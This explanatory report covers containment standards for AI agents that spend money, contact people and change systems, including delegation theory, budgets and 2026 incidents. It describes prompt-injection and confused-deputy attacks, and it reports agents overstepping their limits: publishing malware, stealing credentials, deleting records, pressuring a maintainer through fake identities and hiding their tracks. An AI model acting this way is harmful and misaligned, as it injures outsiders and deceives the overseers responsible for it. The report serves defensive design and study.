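# Containment standards for AI agents that use tools, spend money, contact people and change systems

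## What AI agents can do and what it means to contain them

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan steps and carry out actions towards a goal. A chatbot asked about flights produces text for a person to act on, while an agent with a browser and a stored credit card can book the flight. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work. Private users run them too. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and works on its owner's files, email and calendar.

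Containing an AI agent means limiting what it can access and affect, enforcing those limits outside the model, and being able to halt the agent and reverse what it did. Where these limits can be placed depends on how the agent acts.

### How an agent acts

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a search, a payment or a database write.

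An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. The model can act on a file or a bank account only by writing a request, which ordinary software around it, called the runtime, carries out. Pirch and colleagues describe a simple case in which a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, stored facts such as the user's location, and the user's message. The model outputs structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The runtime reads that text, calls the weather service, adds the forecast to the running list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then outputs a request to write to the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the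 runtime reaches a maximum number of steps, and the user then gets a reply.

A timer or a signal from another program can start the loop without anyone typing anything. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task, as six cyber security agencies from five countries note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

Before the model's request is executed, it always passes through software that people wrote and can change. A limit placed in that software works whatever the model has written. The loop also has a weak point, because the user's instruction, a web page and a stranger's email all end up in the same list of messages. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text mixed in this way in all four OpenClaw-style agents they examined. This mixing allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads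 and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Many runtimes try to contain agents by adding security rules to their standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such rules, so later text can override them. A line in the prompt about never paying more than €100 is therefore guidance to the model, and the limit is enforced only when something outside the model, such as the payment service, rejects any larger sum.

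### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do and how closely people supervise them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the full range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without human approval.

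IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with three software engineering agents. The first can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but cannot write to files or reach outside systems, so it has a good deal of autonomy but a small action-space. The second can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step, so it has a large action-space but little autonomy. The third browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result on its own, so it has a good deal of autonomy and a large action-space.

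An agent's action-space depends on which systems its tools reach (a closed test environment, the organisation's own databases, or outside services) and on whether the tools can only read or also write. It is harder to assess for agents that operate a computer directly, by mouse and keyboard, because such an agent may have only one tool listed but can do whatever a person could do at that screen.

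For autonomy, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action.
- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
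- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval during the task, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

These levels describe the setup around the model, which a deployer (the organisation or person who puts an agent to work and grants its permissions) can change in an afternoon. For payments, moving from the second level to the third may only require changing one number in a settings file.

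The distinction is useful because, in IMDA's scheme for assessing risk, more autonomy makes an error more likely, while access to sensitive data, write permission and irreversible actions make an error more harmful. A deployer worried about a rare but severe mistake can add approvals or remove the tool that would make the mistake possible, but only removing the tool still works when the person approving has stopped paying attention.

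### Four kinds of action

For the purpose of writing rules, an agent's actions fall into four kinds: using tools, spending money, contacting outsiders, and changing files or external systems. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), two of whom work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, includes all four in a longer list of agent capabilities. The kinds overlap because an agent also uses tools to do the other three, so "using tools" here covers calls that mainly fetch or compute something.

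Looking up a weather forecast, for example, changes nothing in the world and is usually harmless. But a query can send confidential data to the company that answers it, which harms the people whose data it is, and nobody can recall the data once it has been sent. A flood of queries can also disrupt the outside service, and an answer may contain an injected instruction that leads the agent to take a more harmful action later.

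An agent can spend money on something as simple as renewing a software subscription. Some payments can be refunded, but others create obligations. IMDA singles out entering into a contract or a sale as a change that is hard to reverse. The account holder usually bears the first loss, although a seller who has shipped the goods can also lose money if the customer disowns the order.

An agent that emails a supplier to cancel a delivery is contacting an outsider. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can rebook a wrong one, with an agent that sends email to external parties. The emailing agent can send a correction, but the supplier has already read the first message and may have acted on it. The supplier also never agreed to deal with an agent. The deployer is exposed too, because what Khoo and colleagues list as "official communication" formally represents an organisation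 and goes out without human oversight.

The fourth kind of action is changing systems, such as deleting old records from a customer database. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, says these agents can modify file systems, install packages, launch processes, access networks and operate around credentials. Undoing a change depends largely on preparation, above all on having a recent backup that the agent could not reach. Harm spreads to everyone who relies on the altered system. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does, and investigators then lack the records that would show what happened.

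Real tasks combine the four kinds of action. The same agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's privileges and can alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. The audit log looks normal because every entry is under a trusted agent's name.

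### Limits outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to follow what users intend. This training reduces the number of bad actions a model requests, and containment deals with those it still requests. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares containment to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. The paper assumes nothing about the model's character and treats it as a source that might emit any action its interface allows. Under that assumption, it gives a machine-checked proof that the software surrounding the model in PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, blocks every forbidden effect.

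The proof holds only if every outside effect passes through the checked interface. A bug in the operating system beneath that interface could let an effect bypass it. Moon and Varshney also limit their method to failures at the boundary between agent and world, such as irreversible financial actions, destroyed files and modified databases. The method does not cover truthfulness, so an agent with permission to email customers can tell them something false while its containment works perfectly. Training is therefore still needed even with good containment.

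Most of the practical vocabulary comes from older computer security. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a program can reach only what its operator has permitted. An allowlist names the permitted destinations, tools or payees, and the software refuses everything else. An approval gate requires the agent to wait for a human to agree before it acts.

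Several of these measures appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an October document from the US standards institute and two US security agencies. US documents of that month use "SI" for "AI" because a presidential order of 29 September renamed the technology for federal agencies while keeping its existing legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The three agencies recommend least privilege, a strict allowlist for network access where possible, and mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. Their term "SI control incident" covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and excludes those resulting from prompt injection. That distinction is useful to investigators, but an allowlist of payees stops a stray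 payment in either case.

Limits work best in layers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) nests them, from a sandbox around the process, through restrictions on files and networks, to caps on the request rate and budget. Each layer reduces what the agent can do, but a well-contained agent needs less supervision. The framework's example is Codex CLI, a coding agent whose designers could offer a "full-auto" mode because a sandbox limits the damage. This tradeoff works for files inside the sandbox, but a payment or an email takes effect outside it, so the deployer needs another limit, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients.

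Damage that builds up from steps that each look fine is harder to catch. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hospital agent that, with no attacker involved, speeds up several discharges. Each is justified, but together they breach the observation period that the care rules require. An approval gate that examines one action at a time would let every discharge through, just as a €100 limit per payment lets through fifty payments of €99. Enforcing a limit on the total requires keeping count across actions.

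### Guidance, standards, protocols and law

The rules for agents come in four forms with very different force. One is voluntary guidance, which nobody has to follow. Examples include IMDA's framework and the October key practices, which NIST, NSA and CISA label voluntary in the first sentence. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described that month's federal guidance on sandboxes for model tests as voluntary and the government's most detailed so far.

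A certifiable standard states requirements precisely enough for an outside auditor to check an organisation against them and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, is a long-established example. The certificate shows that the organisation met the requirements at the time of the audit, and its usefulness depends on what those requirements cover.

A technical protocol is a shared format that lets programs work together. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another. Protocols spread without legal force because software that does not follow them fails to connect. They do not determine whether an action is allowed. *Securing Agentic AI* finds that tool protocols define which actions are available and governing standards define which sequences of actions are permitted, but no mechanism in use connects the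 two.

Binding law carries penalties or liability, but it tends to be general. Khoo and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act sets out clear principles for managing risk but does not examine specific technical measures. An engineer deciding whether an agent may delete records will not find the answer in the Act. The forms can also combine, as when a customer makes voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

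Governance of AI agents has to be stable, meaning that the rules and the bodies responsible for them keep working when the model is replaced, agents delegate to other agents, or the number of actions grows. All three changes already cause problems. Pirch and colleagues note that the same written task description can lead to different tool calls under a different model, which weakens any approval based on tests of the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can spread to the first. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

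Khoo and colleagues argue for attaching controls to capabilities rather than individual tools, because several rival products perform the same web search, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can both read and change code. Controls written for each tool soon become obsolete and inconsistent. A rule that an agent may pay only the payees on a list still works when the model or payment tool changes, provided that someone is responsible for maintaining the list and the agent cannot edit it.

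## What the theory of delegation and access control requires

A list of approved payees addresses one case of a general problem, which is how to let a program act on someone's authority without letting it do more than they intended. Computer scientists studied this problem for decades before language models existed, and much of what a containment standard needs follows from their work. AI agents make the problem harder because they read text written by strangers, create other agents and act faster than anyone can check.

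### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied it to every program and user of a computer system. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005).

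The principle of least privilege does not determine whose privileges a program is using at a given moment. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

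Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own licence, and no way to express which one it was relying on for a particular write. The code contained no mistake that a programmer could simply fix. Adding checks on file names shifted the problem without solving it, and the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object it names. The compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user supplies a ticket for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk have since proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems and ordinary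 access control are fundamentally different, so the choice between them affects more than how permissions are recorded.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a close modern parallel in which an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. The remedy is to have the agent act with the employee's permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) generalises this to a whole chain of delegation, whose authority it computes as the permissions that all the chain's members share.

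That remedy works only if the software can identify the source of a request. Prompt injection prevents this because the model receives planted text alongside the user's request. Training models to rank instructions by source, or marking untrusted passages, reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the problem is architectural.

An agent that holds privileges and reads outsiders' text is therefore a confused deputy even before anyone attacks it. For this reason, *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) treats any agent that has read a tool's output, a shared memory or another agent's message as an adversary. Capabilities alone do not solve this problem. The fixed code in Hardy's compiler would always use the user's capability to write the user's output, but planted instructions can lead an agent with capabilities for both the payroll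 and the outbox to use the wrong one. The agent's set of capabilities has to be small enough that a wrong choice does little harm.

### Rules for actions and sub-agents

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, state least privilege for agents as a test that software can run before each action:

allow action a by agent i only if cap(a) ⊆ K(i)

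Here cap(a) is the set of capabilities the action needs, K(i) is the set the deployer has given the agent, and ⊆ means "lies entirely within". K(i) can include parameter ranges and rate limits as well as services. For example, if an agent may issue refunds of up to $50, an $80 refund needs a capability outside K(i), so the software blocks it or sends it to a human for approval.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds it difficult to constrain everything an agent might do, and easier to constrain the resources it can reach. This favours writing K(i) as limits on accounts, folders and recipients rather than as a long list of forbidden behaviour.

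A similar rule governs delegation, in which one agent hands part of its task to another:

K(child) ⊆ K(parent)

A sub-agent can receive only capabilities that its parent has. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that under this rule authority can never grow along a chain of delegation, however long. Tran-Truong and colleagues apply the rule to the purpose of the task, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of further delegations allowed. In their example, one agent summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a second. A malicious clause in the contract tells the formatter to send the text to an outside web address. The formatter may send data only in the reply to the user, so the software blocks the transfer. The formatter also cannot create a helper with permission to use the outside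 address, because it does not have that permission itself.

Every link in a chain of delegation needs checking at the time of use. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs its grant. The verifying software then checks each step from the last agent back to the original policy, confirming that the signature is genuine, that the grant did not widen and that nobody has revoked it, without relying on earlier results. Revocation matters because a sub-agent waiting in a queue may start work after the user has cancelled the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues revoke every grant that descends from a revoked one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. This suits a translation agent serving two departments, provided it stops working for the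 department that cancelled.

The subset rule has two gaps. It does not limit the total use of anything an agent can use up. A parent allowed to spend $2,000 a day could create ten sub-agents with the same allowance, and together they could spend $20,000 a day without any of them breaking the rule. The rule also leaves information uncontrolled. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) lets a data owner cap what any sub-agent may obtain, but acknowledges that the cap does not limit what the sub-agent learns from its parent. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing property confinement, which means that a program can use data but cannot release it.

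Outsiders who deal with an agent need to verify its authority too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that third parties be able to confirm that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and whether it has permission for the specific action. Identity protocols can carry this information, but knowing whose agent it is does not limit what it may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability, so a record of permissions does not establish who is accountable for the result. *AESP* (2026) notes that this framework covers monitoring and rollback as well as permissions, but leaves implementation to later work.

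### Budgets for what cannot be undone

An agent can do a great deal of harm through small actions that all pass the capability test. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for military agents, responds with an irreversibility budget:

ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ) < B

Each a is one tool call, numbered in order up to the most recent, t. Its score, ι(a), runs from 0 for a call that leaves nothing to undo to 1 for the most irreversible. A commander sets the budget, B. When the total score reaches B, the agent pauses until a human authorises it to continue. A group of agents also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's scenario, eight surveillance drones have 5 points each, or 40 in all, but the formation may use only 25.

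*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) adapts the idea to businesses and replaces the score with an estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. Its motivating example is a company whose fifty purchasing agents all respond to the same price spike by buying. Each order is within its own limit of $50,000, but the company tolerates only $250,000 of exposure in a day. In a simulation, agents with only individual limits exceeded that tolerance by a factor of 2.4 on average.

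If software adds up the damage only after each action, the last action can take the total well past the budget. Mohammadi's design reserves the estimated loss before the action, then confirms or cancels the reservation. It checks the balances of the agent, its workflow and the whole company together, so two agents cannot both use the same last $200 of the budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies similar logic to transactions generally. It reserves capacity under both a per-transaction limit and an aggregate limit before issuing a single-use credential.

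### Attested facts

A payment can go to an approved payee, for a permitted sum and within budget, and still be wrong because the goods never arrived. The capability test cannot detect this because it covers only the request. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent authorities attest to the facts a high-risk action depends on, much as a pharmacist relies on a doctor's licence and a patient's record without inspecting the doctor's reasoning.

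Under this proposal the agent has no authority to carry out the action itself. It declares the action to a central service, the hub, which replies with a unique identifier and a list of the facts required. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from a separate source. It cannot forge these statements because it does not have the signing keys. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different action or keep it for later. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy and refuses the action unless every condition holds. To release new software, for example, an agent would need a testing service to confirm that the tests passed, a review system to confirm two approvals, and a security scanner to confirm that there were no serious vulnerabilities.

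The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. A compromised testing service would defeat the check, and a licence could lapse in the minutes before its attestation expires. Salfeld-Nebgen also lets each organisation decide which actions count as high-risk. Attestation still catches a kind of error that limits on tools or amounts cannot, and it needs no human reviewer when the facts are already in reliable databases.

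### An invented example: a purchasing agent

Suppose a purchasing agent can make 60 payments an hour of $200 each. If it starts paying the wrong supplier at that rate and nobody notices for three hours, it makes 180 payments and loses $36,000.

A $2,000 daily cap enforced by the payment service stops the agent after ten payments, or ten minutes. The other 170 attempts fail, and the sudden run of refusals gives staff a reason to investigate. If the agent had already spent $1,500 correctly that day, it could lose at most $500. If the three hours span midnight, a cap that resets at midnight allows a loss of $4,000, while a cap on any 24-hour period limits it to $2,000. With either cap, an error that goes unnoticed for a week can cost about $14,000.

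The cap counts the total, so an agent cannot spend more by splitting payments. Many deployers would think first of requiring human approval for large payments, but splitting can evade that. An approval threshold of $500 triggers no reviews here, because every payment is $200. An agent that a fraudster has misled could also pay a false invoice of $5,000 in 25 instalments of $200 without any human seeing one. Lowering the threshold to $150 sends every $200 payment to a reviewer, but an agent that splits each into two payments of $100 avoids review. At 60 payments an hour, it could still lose $18,000 in three hours.

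The designs also differ in how much human attention they need.

| Design | Human reviews per 1,000 payments | Loss in the three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 1,000 | None, if the reviewer catches every error |
| Approve payments above $500 | 0 | $36,000 |
| Approve payments above $150, agent splits into $100 payments | 0 | $18,000 |
| $2,000 daily cap, then stop | 0 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 daily cap, human may release $2,000 more at a time | Up to 99 | $2,000, plus up to $2,000 for each mistaken release |

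The figure of 99 assumes that the agent makes all 1,000 payments, worth $200,000, in one day. That total divides into 100 blocks of $2,000, and all but the first need review. A reviewer who releases blocks without checking them can still allow the full $36,000 loss with 17 approvals, so the quality of human approval still matters.

The hard stop has a different drawback, which is that 1,000 legitimate payments take at least 100 days. A business that makes eight such payments a day would never reach the cap, but the agent would be useless to one that makes 200. A deployer therefore has to base the cap on the normal workload rather than the agent's maximum speed. Attestation would help both businesses if the error were paying one invoice repeatedly, because the accounts system would not confirm that the invoice was still unpaid.

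### Where the rules fall short

Actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. An agent allowed to read a customer's file and send email passes the capability test at each step, even when it emails the file to a stranger. The usual remedy is to make each check depend on what the agent has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes software that tracks a session and, once the agent has read data, requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an allowlist. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that uses session history and budgets to reject prohibited combinations of actions. However, someone has to think of those combinations beforehand. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that attestation would not stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through individually legitimate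 steps.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot always distinguish leaks from harmless messages if it checks only the agent, the purpose, the type of data and the destination, and not the text. Suppose an agent knows about an unpublished security flaw and has permission to post comments on a public code review. A harmless comment and one that reveals the flaw can match on all four attributes, so a monitor that permits the first must also permit the second. Deployers can inspect the text on channels that outsiders can see, but in the same paper a monitor that blocked all messages containing the secret also blocked four of five legitimate ones. It is easier to give agents few such channels.

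Irreversibility is hard to score. Waghmare and Sufi call an action exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public post fails the last condition. Restoring an old copy of a file can also wipe out a colleague's later edits. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, and one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were higher. The differences partly reflect assumptions, such as whether an outsider would see the change, so they don't show that either set was wrong. A standard would have to spell out such assumptions because the ratings depend so heavily on them.

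Several papers try to improve on a yes-or-no label for reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) searches for actions that would reverse a proposed one and assigns zero reversibility to any action with an external side effect. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) examines whether the agent can undo an action within a fixed cost limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changing the tools can lower the cost of undoing an action, for instance by adding a cancel function or postponing the irreversible step. An email service could, for example, hold messages for ten minutes before sending them.

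Any errors in the scores carry over into the budgets. Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side, because a score that is too low lets losses through unnoticed, while one that is too high blocks useful work and prompts complaints. The scores come from tool specifications and a trusted pricing service, never from the model, and the system gives unrecognised actions the highest matching score. Two problems remain open. One event can make many losses harder to recover at once, so adding up separate estimates gives too low a total. Money, lost data and damaged reputation also have no common unit, and may need separate budgets. The hypothetical purchasing agent was an easy case because its harm was already in dollars. For emails or deletions, a daily count may be cruder than a score but easier to audit.

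The remaining objection is that tight limits make the agent less useful. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that access control must be judged partly by how well it distributes the rights that cooperation needs. Least privilege is hard to apply because an agent plans as it works, so the deployer may not know in advance which permissions the task will need. A busy period can also use up a budget and block ordinary work afterwards, and Mohammadi warns that an attacker could exhaust a budget deliberately to stop a company's agents. Giving each workflow its own sub-budget reduces this danger, as does letting people grant exceptions through a limited, recorded process.

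Another reply is to apply restrictions where they matter most. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, let agents sort support tickets freely, schedule payments within limits on amount and vendor, and write to production databases only with human authorisation. They count monitoring, retries and escalation as a permanent running cost of agents, which they call a stochastic tax. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise accepts that collecting several attestations may be disproportionate for routine operations. These replies reduce the loss of usefulness, but some loss comes with the protection, because a cap that never stops a legitimate payment is probably too high to stop many bad ones.

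### Requirements for a containment standard

The theory yields ten requirements. Incidents, experiments and existing standards can show whether each one is necessary, achievable and already in force.

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through a check that the model cannot alter or avoid.
2. The deployer grants each agent only the resources its task needs, and the software refuses everything else.
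3. An agent acting for a user cannot do what that user may not do, and third parties can verify whom it represents and what it may do.
4. A sub-agent never has more authority than its parent, and all sub-agents draw on one shared budget for money and other things they can use up.
5. Cancelling a task stops all work that depends on it, including work still waiting in a queue.
6. Limits apply to totals over time and across agents, and the software reserves the amount before the action takes place.
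7. Checks on outgoing messages take account of what the agent has already read, and someone or something inspects the content where outsiders can see it.
8. Each tool has a stated and tested way to undo its effects, and the software treats a tool without one as irreversible.
9. For designated high-risk actions, independent sources confirm the relevant facts shortly before the action.
10. A named person or body maintains the limits, and the number of human reviews stays within what reviewers can do with care.

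## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

Requirements derived from theory may guard against failures that rarely happen in practice. Seven incidents that became public between July and September 2026 offer a first check of whether this is so. One involved an ordinary user who wanted a gym class. The other six happened while two AI companies and a government institute were testing how well models can hack. These six are much better documented publicly because the testers kept transcripts of what the agents did. In all seven, the agent was pursuing the task its user or tester had set, and no outsider had tricked it.

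Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes two causes of these incidents. In an authority failure, the agent uses access it already has to do something nobody meant to allow. In a containment failure, it defeats the controls meant to contain it. A stronger sandbox helps against containment failures but does nothing about an agent whose permissions were too broad.

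### Access wider than the authority

In a small incident reported by ABC News on 10 August 2026, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal and the assistant could not reverse it, according to a notice that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published the next day. ASD cites the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

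The booking system let the assistant change another customer's place, which the user had no authority to do. Only the gym or its software supplier could add a check to prevent this. ASD recommends that users review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with other people or outside services. Approval would have helped here only if the request had shown that someone else would lose their place.

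In a much more serious incident, agents exceeded their authority at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. A sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity.

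In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project to try to solve the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and tried to discredit Demir from another fake account.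 The maintainer rejected the code.

The sandbox worked throughout, but nothing limited what the agents could do to the outside world once they had reached it. They needed to download software, not to post messages or open accounts. An allowlist of websites would have solved only part of the problem, because GitHub, where the agent found its target, is also a common source of tools. AISI needed a control that let agents read from such a site but not write to it.

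AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. Its investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. One agent had also left public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

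The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access case by case. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### Whether better information would have stopped the agent

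AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. Mythos 5 had also described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested an easy remedy, making sure the agent knew the people were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that remedy at AISI. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the software around the model periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone.

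Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of added evidence. Yet when asked directly, the same model needed only about four to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attack rate to 3 in 25 samples. That section was in the summary. Deployers usually put rules about scope in the prompt, where a ban might work more reliably.

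The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters to anyone who certifies agents, because an assessor who asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer was acceptable would often have been told no, even when the model was about to do it. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in several other models.

They also ran 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The successor was also much more likely to suspect that its alignment was being tested, which may partly explain its lower rate. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, rather than the harm the attack would cause. This supports putting obstacles in an agent's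 way, although a more capable model may get past the ones that stopped Mythos 5.

### A limit that existed only in the instructions

Anthropic's incidents do not fit neatly into either of Bhushan's categories. The agents did not break through a barrier, but their testers believed there was one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in environments supplied by an outside company, Irregular. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, and neither company knew.

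Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September. Each agent had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers and had no instructions on where it could look. The agents worked for 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic found the run, from January, in August |
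| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
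| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Much of what the agents did was hard to reverse. Removing the package from PyPI prevented further installations, but 15 real systems had already run it. The security company could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the agent's access to its database. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted would have needed a backup to restore them.

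The Mythos 5 run also shows a gap in payment limits. The agent needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it thought that getting one required a phone number, which cost money it had not been given. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, and turned to a free email provider only when these attempts failed. A spending cap covers only the account that a deployer gives an agent, so in this case protecting other people's money required limiting which services the agent could reach.

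In all four cases, the isolation described in the instructions was missing. Testing every route to the internet before the runs began could have revealed the error, and live monitoring could have revealed it within hours. The two companies involved also each needed to know which of them was responsible for checking. Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

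Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and arguably had reason to think everything was simulated. In September it acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

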